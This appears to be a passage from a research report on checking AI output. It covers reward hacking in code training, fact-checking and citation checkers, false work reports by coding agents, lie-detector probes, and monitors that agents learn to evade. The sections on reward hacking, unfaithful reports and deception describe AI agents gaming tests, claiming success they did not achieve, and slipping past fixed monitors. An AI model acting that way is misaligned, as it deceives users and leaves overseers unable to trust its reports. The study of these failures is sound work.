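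In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review AI-written code. Monperrus writes that reviewers approve such code because it looks right and passes the tests, so their approval gives little assurance while the queue of unreviewed changes grows. Under the proposal, independent AI agents would review routine changes and people would handle the risky ones.

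Monperrus acknowledges that models from one family may share blind spots and suggests requiring several different models to agree. But Paina and colleagues found similarity between models, which makes this safeguard weaker than it sounds. The results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that human review is still useful, because Opus 5 found more bugs than people did but missed about a fifth of the bugs that people caught.

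### When models train against the tests

A check comes under more pressure when a producer is trained on its verdicts. OpenAI keeps the check it uses in training separate from the reviewer it gives to developers. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the training check should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, and can use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't have.

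The Qwen team trained a model on software tasks drawn from real repairs, with tests that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. The tests still sometimes checked for something that the task description didn't mention. Tasks that the model never solved were faulty much more often than others, so faulty tasks caused some of the model's apparent failures.

Reward hacking caused the opposite error, in which tests passed solutions that the model had obtained by improper shortcuts. The team added a monitor that examined the full record of the model's actions, and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent records for new kinds of shortcut and added them to the monitor. *The Verification Horizon* gives the average results on three benchmarks:

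| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no reward hacking detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, reward hacking detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was higher without the monitor, so someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. Late in the unmonitored training, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply. The Qwen team's general argument predicts this gap between a proxy and what people want.

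The monitor result supports the team's remedy of updating the check as the model improves. However, the monitor also determined which solutions counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut the monitor missed, it would appear in the table as an honest success. People would have to audit a sample of the clean solutions to estimate how often this happened.

Running the program also helped against reward hacking in website design, where ordinary tests cover little of what users care about. Judges that looked only at code and screenshots were vulnerable to reward hacking. A judge that used the site in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, was less vulnerable and led to higher-quality sites.

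The closest thing to deliberate deception in these training experiments is reward hacking. The Backdoor Code game tested hidden flaws directly, but its reviewers couldn't run the program. Good recall on ordinary bugs is therefore weak evidence about a capable producer who plants a flaw in code that the tests don't cover and the reviewer won't check.

### HAWK and the value of a later check

Tests are almost no help in checking some properties. For example, a digital signature scheme lets people confirm who sent a message. Tests can show that genuine signatures pass, but not that nobody will ever find a way to forge one. People have to look for an attack, and confidence in the scheme grows as capable people fail to find one.

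HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists researchers at the university and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, among HAWK's creators. The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that the company's researchers had found a much better attack with the help of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

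The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a 128-bit strength, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

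HAWK, like the stored Olympic doping samples, had stayed the same while its checkers improved. The late discovery did no damage because no production system used the scheme. If companies had already adopted HAWK, a criminal could have used the same kind of AI model to look for the attack first.

The Anthropic researchers also improved the best attack on a shortened version of the encryption standard AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but this doesn't threaten AES as people use it. That AES has now withstood a stronger checker is a better reason to trust it than another year of the same reviews would have been. Ordinary software gains less from such late checks because developers keep changing it, and each change can introduce flaws that earlier reviews couldn't have caught.

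## Checking factual claims

A reader can often check a factual claim by looking it up, even though it can't be run like a program. Public records give the checker evidence that the writer didn't produce and usually can't alter. If a chatbot tells voters that registration closes on October 30 and the state's election website lists October 19, a voter who checks the website can catch the error, however well the chatbot writes.

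However, the writer chooses which claims to make, and some are much harder to look up than others:

| Claim | Example | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One accessible record settles it | A paper in a reference list exists | A few database lookups, often for less than a cent |
| It needs evidence from many sources | A treatment works better than the alternatives | About a dollar for an AI agent, or up to several hours for an expert |
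| No public record exists | Two ministers reached an agreement in private | A witness, a private file or a new experiment, if the checker can get one |

A dishonest writer can avoid claims that are easy to look up. For example, the writer can cite a real paper that doesn't support the point instead of inventing one, and the checker then has to read the paper.

### How automated fact-checking works

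SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, became a widely used program for checking long answers from language models. It uses a language model and Google Search:

1. The model splits the text into single facts. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two facts.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".
3. It drops facts that have nothing to do with the question.
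4. It writes a search query for each remaining fact and collects the results, five times by default.
5. It compares the fact with the results and decides whether they support it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on 786 facts from AI-written biographies. SAFE's verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 84.5% of the time. Checking one biography cost about $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes.

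An older program, FActScore, compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page. It cost two cents per biography but agreed with the raters only 70% of the time. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director.

Zhao and colleagues built a program that searches Wikipedia first, then searches Google once if it finds no support there. Its verdicts matched the raters' 89.3% of the time, and checking each biography took seven minutes and cost seven cents. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates or misleading fragments, so they didn't make it more accurate.

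Mistakes can also arise before the search. Human raters in *VERISCORE* (2024) found that SAFE often split texts into overlapping facts, so one error could count several times. Some of its facts were too vague to check.

### Citations

Language models often invent references that look real. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references on computer science topics, and the models made up between 14% and 95% of them. The researchers then used software to look up 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences. The software flagged 2,530, and people confirmed that 739 of those were invalid.

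The software wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in a thousand, but only 29% of its flags were right. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing the flags, which is roughly an hour per flag if they worked full time.

Invalid citations appeared in 1.61% of the papers from 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. These papers had all passed peer review. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

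The software compared only titles, so it would pass a real title with the wrong authors. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, used a stricter test that includes swapped authors, wrong conferences and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The last column below applies the precision formula to a batch in which 2% of citations are false, a rate they consider realistic for a conference:

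| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without lookups | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, without lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Rule-based lookup tool, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

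The DOI lookup is an exact check, but it misses most false citations because many have a working DOI or none. Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's recall but not its precision. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, and every database lacks some real papers.

The combined checker in the last row did much better because a fixed program first compared the details and passed only the uncertain cases to the language model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Even at that limit, about two flags in three would be false alarms, and a person would have to review them.

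Checkers that relied on memory had particular trouble with new papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on a set of papers from 2024 and 2025. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 held steady, possibly because the papers were in their training data. Databases take time to add new work, so looking papers up doesn't fully solve this problem.

A checker who can look up citations in a database keeps an advantage even as producers write more convincingly. A more plausible made-up title may fool a reader or a model working from memory, but the database still won't list it. Sonnet 4.6 was weakest on swapped authors and nearly correct titles, both of which can be checked against a good database record. But a lookup can't show whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

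### Claims that need many sources

AI agents now write long research reports that combine findings from dozens of papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from such reports in their own fields. The researchers mixed in 143 claims whose status they already knew, including 120 they had altered to introduce an error.

The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, so they must have missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. They knew the test contained hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them.

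Huang and colleagues then showed the specialists an AI agent's verdict and evidence for each claim where the two disagreed. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. An analysis of how they used an agent's help explains the improvement:

| Before seeing the agent's evidence | Claims | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
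| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists mostly accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones, but the procedure corrected none of the errors that a specialist and the agent both made.

SAFE's accuracy on these reports was 55.9%, far below its 84.5% agreement with raters on biographies, although the two tests differ in more than the type of claim. It rejected about 59% of supported claims because it checks claims against short search results, and the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a whole paper or several papers.

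The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about important details. Using the same underlying model as SAFE, it was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together lowered the accuracy to 76.3% and the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $42 instead of $232 for a report with 200 claims. By comparison, building the test took experts more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each.

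Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the agent's accuracy to 87.2%. The reports stayed the same, so this doesn't show whether checkers would keep up with better-written reports. Better checkers also expose mistakes in the answer keys. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims. After reviewing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated its real accuracy at 94.7%.

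### Claims with no public record

Huang and colleagues compare their checkers to expert literature reviewers, who can't run an experiment when the literature is silent or contradictory. Confirming a laboratory measurement that nobody has repeated may take as much work as making it did, or even more, as with Jason Wei's example of a new diet.

A claim about a private conversation may be impossible to settle if the people involved disagree and nobody took notes. An AI agent's claim to have run a test may also be impossible to settle unless someone else has a log of its actions.

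A checker that can't verify a claim can still avoid wrongly accepting it by marking it as undecided. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for evaluating research reports, has its checker label claims "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". With only the first two labels, the checker would have to accept some unsupported claims or reject some true ones.

An "Unknown" verdict is useful only if the reader acts on it. If readers treat it as a pass, a writer does best by making claims nobody can look up. A more capable checker helps little here because, like John Wentworth's buyers and biology readers, it lacks information.

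### Asking a second model instead of a record

Looking things up takes time, so some systems rely on a second model's existing knowledge instead. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is according to another model. In the paper's example, a Llama model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but the correct year is 1941. A Qwen model reads the answer and assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error.

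Their main measure of surprise is

surprise = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the checker gives to each successive word or word fragment in the answer. A one-word answer with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 2, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 100. The checker doesn't have to write anything, which keeps the cost low.

A good checker should score wrong answers as more surprising than right ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the checker scored a randomly chosen wrong answer as more surprising than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking answers by the producer's own uncertainty gave about 60%, because models are often confident in wrong answers.

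Gorbett and Jana then asked whether the checker has to be more capable than the producer. On MMLU, the checker's score correlated only weakly (0.12) with how much better it was than the producer at answering the questions. Some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different families. For example, Qwen-7B scored 90% when it checked OLMo-7B.

On TriviaQA, where models supply answers to trivia questions, a stronger checker helped. The score was 78% for pairs with a large gap in ability and 59% for pairs with a small one. In one pair of almost equally accurate models, the checker did worse than guessing. If neither model has learned a fact, both may rate the same wrong answer as likely to be correct.

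These results give limited support for using checkers from other model families. Models of equal size weren't always equally capable, since Qwen-7B scored about 15 percentage points higher on MMLU than OLMo-7B. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the checker was never less accurate than the producer, so the experiments don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one this way.

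Having the second model answer the question itself and then comparing the two answers worked better, especially on arithmetic word problems (90% versus 62%). This takes more computation and still fails when both models give the same wrong answer.

### Persuasive writing and accuracy

People who can't look a claim up may judge it by how it reads. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news passages were written by a human or an AI, and whether the news was genuine. Participants couldn't tell AI-written passages from human ones, and even small, old models produced convincing text. Accuracy fell after about 30 passages, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

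This study is weak evidence that AI-written falsehoods are harder to spot than human ones, because about 98% of its passages were AI-written, which left little human writing for comparison. Its reported numbers are also inconsistent. If 1,054 people had each rated at least five passages, the study would have had more than 5,000 judgments, but it had only 2,318. Loth and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated detectors trained on one generation of models did worse on the next. But recognizing AI-written text is a separate task from finding falsehoods, since an AI system can write a true story.

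*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about how persuasion affects accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. An AI checker with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of these claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

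Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Several methods of increasing persuasion lowered that share:

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | No clear effect | +4.9 |
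| Telling the model to make up information | No clear effect | −2.5 |

The best prompt told models to use facts and evidence. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of making more claims. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, and neither did a higher number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in biographies, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably and moved on to ones it recalled less reliably.

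When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Particular prompts and training methods reduced accuracy, so the loss isn't an inevitable result of progress.

These methods don't change what the records contain, but they give the checker many more claims to check. Under the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimate to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. An automated checker can check all 22 claims afterward, but few listeners would look up that many during a conversation.

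### Wrong answers about voting

Errors also reach people when the question is simple and a record exists to check the answer against. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used common search queries in voters' own wording.

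Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of AI platforms' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

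Election rules are hard to check partly because there is no single national record of them. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* notes that the rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. A page that was right in 2024 may therefore be wrong in 2026. In separate tests by the center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

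The errors occurred even though the chatbots in the nonprofit's test gave about ten citations per answer across all election questions. A citation helps only if it leads to the current rule and someone checks the answer against that rule. Voters can do this on the official website in a few minutes, but those who do have little need for the chatbot.

A company could instead have its system make the comparison before it answers. The test suggests this would help, because error rates differed widely between chatbots that could all draw on the same public records. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

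## False reports by AI agents about their own work

After hours of work on a task, an AI agent usually writes a short report for a reader who has rarely followed every step. Most claims in such a report are easier to check than a claim about a private conversation, because the software that runs the agent logs each command and its result, and a checker with the log can look up what happened.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects false reports from real programming sessions. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, although its own directory listing showed 10. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished change to the wrong repository. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrote "All tests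 pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. A checker can catch the first and third claims from the log alone. To catch the second, it also has to compare the log with what the user asked for.

### How a report sounds and what the log shows

A checker that has the log may not use it well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases told the customer they had succeeded.

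Five language models then judged a sample of the conversations, including the tool outputs. Their scores ranked a real success above a false claim of success at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident phrases such as "all set" raised their ratings of how likely the task was to be complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome.

A simple program that counted words and phrases ranked 83% of pairs correctly after training on known cases. Because it relies on wording, it needs known cases from each new kind of work.

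False claims were much rarer where someone else could see the result. They made up 3% of failures in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, compared with 45% in airline support and 47% in retail. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways too.

A better procedure helps a language model test claims against the log. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.7% of them with a precision of 78.8%. They then had the same model list each checkable claim and compare it with the log, using a list of common errors as a guide. This time it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims with a precision of 90.9%.

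Those figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported. If only 5% of claims were false or unsupported, precision would fall to about 67% at the same error rates. The test also left out claims that couldn't be settled from the log.

### FormalJudge

The guided checker still leaves each verdict to a language model. FormalJudge (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, *FORMALJUDGE*, February 2026) uses a model only to establish simple facts and leaves the rest to fixed rules. The researchers tested it on agents that had to read a file and write something based on it. In half the cases, they broke the agent's tools so it couldn't get the information it needed.

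1. A language model answers 15 yes-or-no questions about the record, such as whether a tool returned an error. For each question, it sees only the relevant part of the record.
2. Fixed formulas combine the answers. One formula classes a record as deceptive if

   a tool failed AND the agent gave a substantive answer AND it did not disclose a problem.

3. A solver, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, computes the verdict.

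In one case, an agent had to summarize a briefing on media ethics, but the tool for opening the file returned an error. The agent wrote a polished memo about three ethical dilemmas without mentioning the error. A language model that judged the whole record labeled the agent honest, and so did one that first reasoned step by step. FormalJudge's answers to the three questions in the formula were yes, yes and no, so the record was classified as deceptive.

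Zhou and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges. For each size of agent, they collected 200 deceptive and 200 honest records:

| Checker | Accuracy on the smallest agents | Accuracy on the largest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Language models judging the whole record | 78–85% | 62–71% |
| FormalJudge | 91–96% | 91–96% |

Larger agents wrote more convincing fabrications, which misled the judges but didn't change whether a tool had failed. FormalJudge was more than 90% accurate on the largest agents, even with the smallest model answering its questions.

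However, the researchers wrote the rules for the deception test in advance, as questions and formulas. For other tasks, a language model translates the user's request into rules, and accuracy was lower. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, it ranged from 64% to 84% on two other benchmarks, compared with 90% to 97% on the deception test. The researchers traced most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes wrote the wrong rules or misread the record, and the solver can't correct either mistake.

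The deception test also favored the rules, because the researchers' definition of deception was almost exactly what the formula tests. They labeled a record as deceptive if they had broken the tools and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. The result is good evidence that a check can stay accurate against larger agents when its designers know what kind of deception to expect, but little evidence about kinds that nobody has listed.

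### Lie detectors and more capable models

Some claims can't be checked by reading a log or running a command, such as an agent's claim that it did its best on a test or that it doesn't know something about the user. Lie detectors are meant to detect whether a model believes what it says, often with a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They told the models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability.

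The researchers then trained 13 models to deceive without being told to. One of them acted on a belief that the user was a woman, for example by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, where guessing scores 50%:

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to deceive |
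|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 85% | 52% |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

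The two experiments support different conclusions because they vary different things. The first varies capability and keeps the kind of lie the same. The second changes both the kind of lie and how the model came to tell it, using only models with 27 billion parameters. Detection could therefore improve with capability for both kinds of lie and still be much worse for lies that models were trained to tell, but nobody has tested this.

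The researchers also instructed ordinary models to keep the secret about the user's gender. The first probe and the classifier scored close to chance even on these models, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 85%, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

FormalJudge's language-model judges got worse as the agents got larger, while these detectors got better. The judges read the agents' text, which larger agents made more convincing, whereas the detectors had access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning or its answers to further questions. The researchers also retrained three of the four detectors for each model, so those detectors could benefit from improvements in the model.

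A detector with a high average score can also miss many false reports when its false-alarm rate is kept tolerable. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly. When set to flag 2% of ordinary conversation turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even a 2% rate may be too high for long tasks, because an honest record of 20 turns would trigger at least one false alarm about a third of the time if the errors were independent.

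### Detectors and monitors used in training

The models in those tests hadn't trained against the detectors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, the detector did influence training. Canale's example of undetected deception falling from 34% to 14% comes from this study. The models in it answered users while holding sensitive information. In one case, an assistant could tell an activist that a protest was going well and leave out that the activist's personal data had leaked.

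A probe's output determined which of two simulated graders scored each answer. A careful grader penalized the lies that the probe flagged. A cheap grader scored the rest and preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The probe was set to catch 99% of a set of prewritten lies. The 34% and 14% are shares of all the answers the models wrote after training, scored with a separate threshold.

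The lower figure for the largest model is weak evidence that its lies were easier to catch. The probe separated lies from truth very well at every size. Larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which Hollinsworth and colleagues give as one explanation for the trend.

The rate of false alarms depended heavily on the probe's training data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers from models with more than a billion parameters. A probe trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. A company that used a probe on a new kind of work would therefore need reliable examples of lies from that work to train it.

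Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents against monitors that could read the full record. In one task, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or pursued a hidden aim, and a user asked about it. With a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because the monitor caught the early forms and missed later ones. The table shows how often the agents deceived the user after training:

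| Agent | Trained for task rewards only | Fixed monitor | Monitor updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.4% | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 80.0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 80.1% | 7.2% |

These rates are noisy, but the advantage of updating the monitor is large for every agent. The monitor didn't have to be stronger, since a 3-billion-parameter model that kept learning held Qwen3-8B's rate to 5.6%. The results support both the Qwen team's argument that no fixed check stays effective and its remedy of updating the check.

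Before anyone could penalize the agent, a program in the updated system ran an exact check to confirm that the evidence the monitor quoted appeared in the record. When Li and colleagues removed this check in a search task, the system approved about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used a forbidden source of answers almost every time. All the agents were small, so the study doesn't show whether updates would keep pace with a leading model.

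### Induced and natural deception

Researchers induced nearly all the deception in these experiments by instructing models to lie, training them to, breaking their tools or rewarding lies that went unnoticed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why a detector that catches induced lies may miss a model that deceives strategically to achieve its own goal. A trained model may have learned to make false statements as a reflex because they were rewarded, without intending to deceive anyone. A model told to lie may be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed its beliefs so that it thinks its false statement is true.

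Cooney and colleagues tried to rule out reflexive answers by checking that the model's hidden beliefs also affected its behavior on unfamiliar tasks. But showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so their test could include only lies that someone could already detect.

Tests designed to induce deception also overstate how often models deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral cases with versions that add pressure, incentives, opportunities or conflicts. These additions increased deception across nine leading models, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral cases.

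AI agents often make false reports even when nothing induces them to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files they had opened. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

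Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the user after an incomplete review. They weren't harder to catch either, because a better-written report doesn't change which files the agent opened. A language model still had to read each report to determine what it claimed.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports by the agents made up a growing share of those problems. The analysis covers only problems that developers noticed and raised.

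These natural cases don't establish that the agent intended to deceive, since it may believe that it ran the tests. Intent often makes no difference to a user who relies on the report, and comparing the report with the log catches the false claim either way. This check can stay accurate as agents improve if the log is complete and the agent can't alter it. The second condition can fail. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

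A checker that can't settle a claim from the log has to work out what the agent believed. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can predict spontaneous deception before it shows in the agent's behavior. But none of these experiments measured whether deliberate, uninduced deception becomes harder to detect as models grow more capable.

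## Malware

*Malware* is software that harms the people who run it or acts against their wishes. A detector has to distinguish it from a far larger number of harmless programs. A file that arrives by email or download has a name and description chosen by its author, but no log of what it has done. The producer hides the program's purpose, can often test it against well-known detectors, and decides when to release it. The checker can examine the whole program and can continue after its release.

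### What detectors examine

Detectors use four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the detector examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether the file contains a short sequence of bytes from known malware | Rarely catches new programs |
| Structure | The file's size, the text in it and the system functions it uses, without running it | These details change from one version to the next |
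| Behavior | What the program does in a sandbox, such as starting other programs or changing settings | Can take five minutes or more, and covers only what happens during the run |
| Reverse engineering | What the code does, reconstructed piece by piece | Slow, expert work |

The slower methods can't check every file. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Running each one for five minutes would take about 16,000 sandboxes operating around the clock, not counting harmless files.

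A signature check is exact, but it tests only whether a file contains certain bytes. No fixed rule decides whether a program is malicious. A thief can do harm with the same kind of remote-access program that a help desk uses, and the evidence that separates the two uses may lie outside the file.

### Cohen's proof

A virus, in the strict sense, is a program that spreads by infecting other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can identify every virus without error. The proof adapts the argument that the halting problem is undecidable. For any detector, someone could write a program *P* that runs the detector on *P* itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus", so either verdict is wrong.

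The proof shows that every detector is wrong about at least one possible program, but not that such programs are common. A detector could fail on *P* and still be right about every file its users ever receive. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that most important problems in computer security have no perfect solution, so people have to redefine them and look for methods that work well in practice.

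The proof also applies equally to the detectors of 1984 and to any future ones, so it can't show whether detectors are becoming more or less effective against malware.

### Project Ire

In August 2025, Microsoft introduced Project Ire, an AI agent that reverse engineers a file without being told where it came from. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the process:

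1. Automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve a closer look.
2. Other tools reconstruct the control flow, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.
3. A language model works through the important functions. It can call on decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code.
4. Each finding goes into a "chain of evidence" that an analyst can audit.
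5. A validator compares the claims in the report with that evidence, drawing on statements from Microsoft's own malware experts.
6. The agent writes a final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

In one case, the agent correctly identified a program as a tool for disabling antivirus software but misread the purpose of another of its functions. The validator marked the claim about that function as unsupported.

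Microsoft tested the agent twice. The first test used Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows work with hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers had used, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated system at Microsoft could classify and that were waiting for an expert to review them.

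| Test | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Files that other systems couldn't classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

These figures imply that a little over half the files in each test were malicious. In the second test, the agent would have caught roughly 580 malicious files, missed more than 1,600 and raised about 70 false alarms. The high precision depends on the large share of malicious files. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4% for the drivers and less than 1% for the hard files.

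Recall fell by more than two-thirds between the tests, while the false-alarm rate only doubled, so on hard files the agent failed mainly by missing malware. Other systems had already removed the easier malware from this set, so the agent's 26% recall here doesn't estimate its recall on malware in general. If those systems catch 950 of 1,000 malicious files and the agent catches 26% of the remaining 50, it adds 13, which raises total recall from 95% to 96.3% and spares the experts some work.

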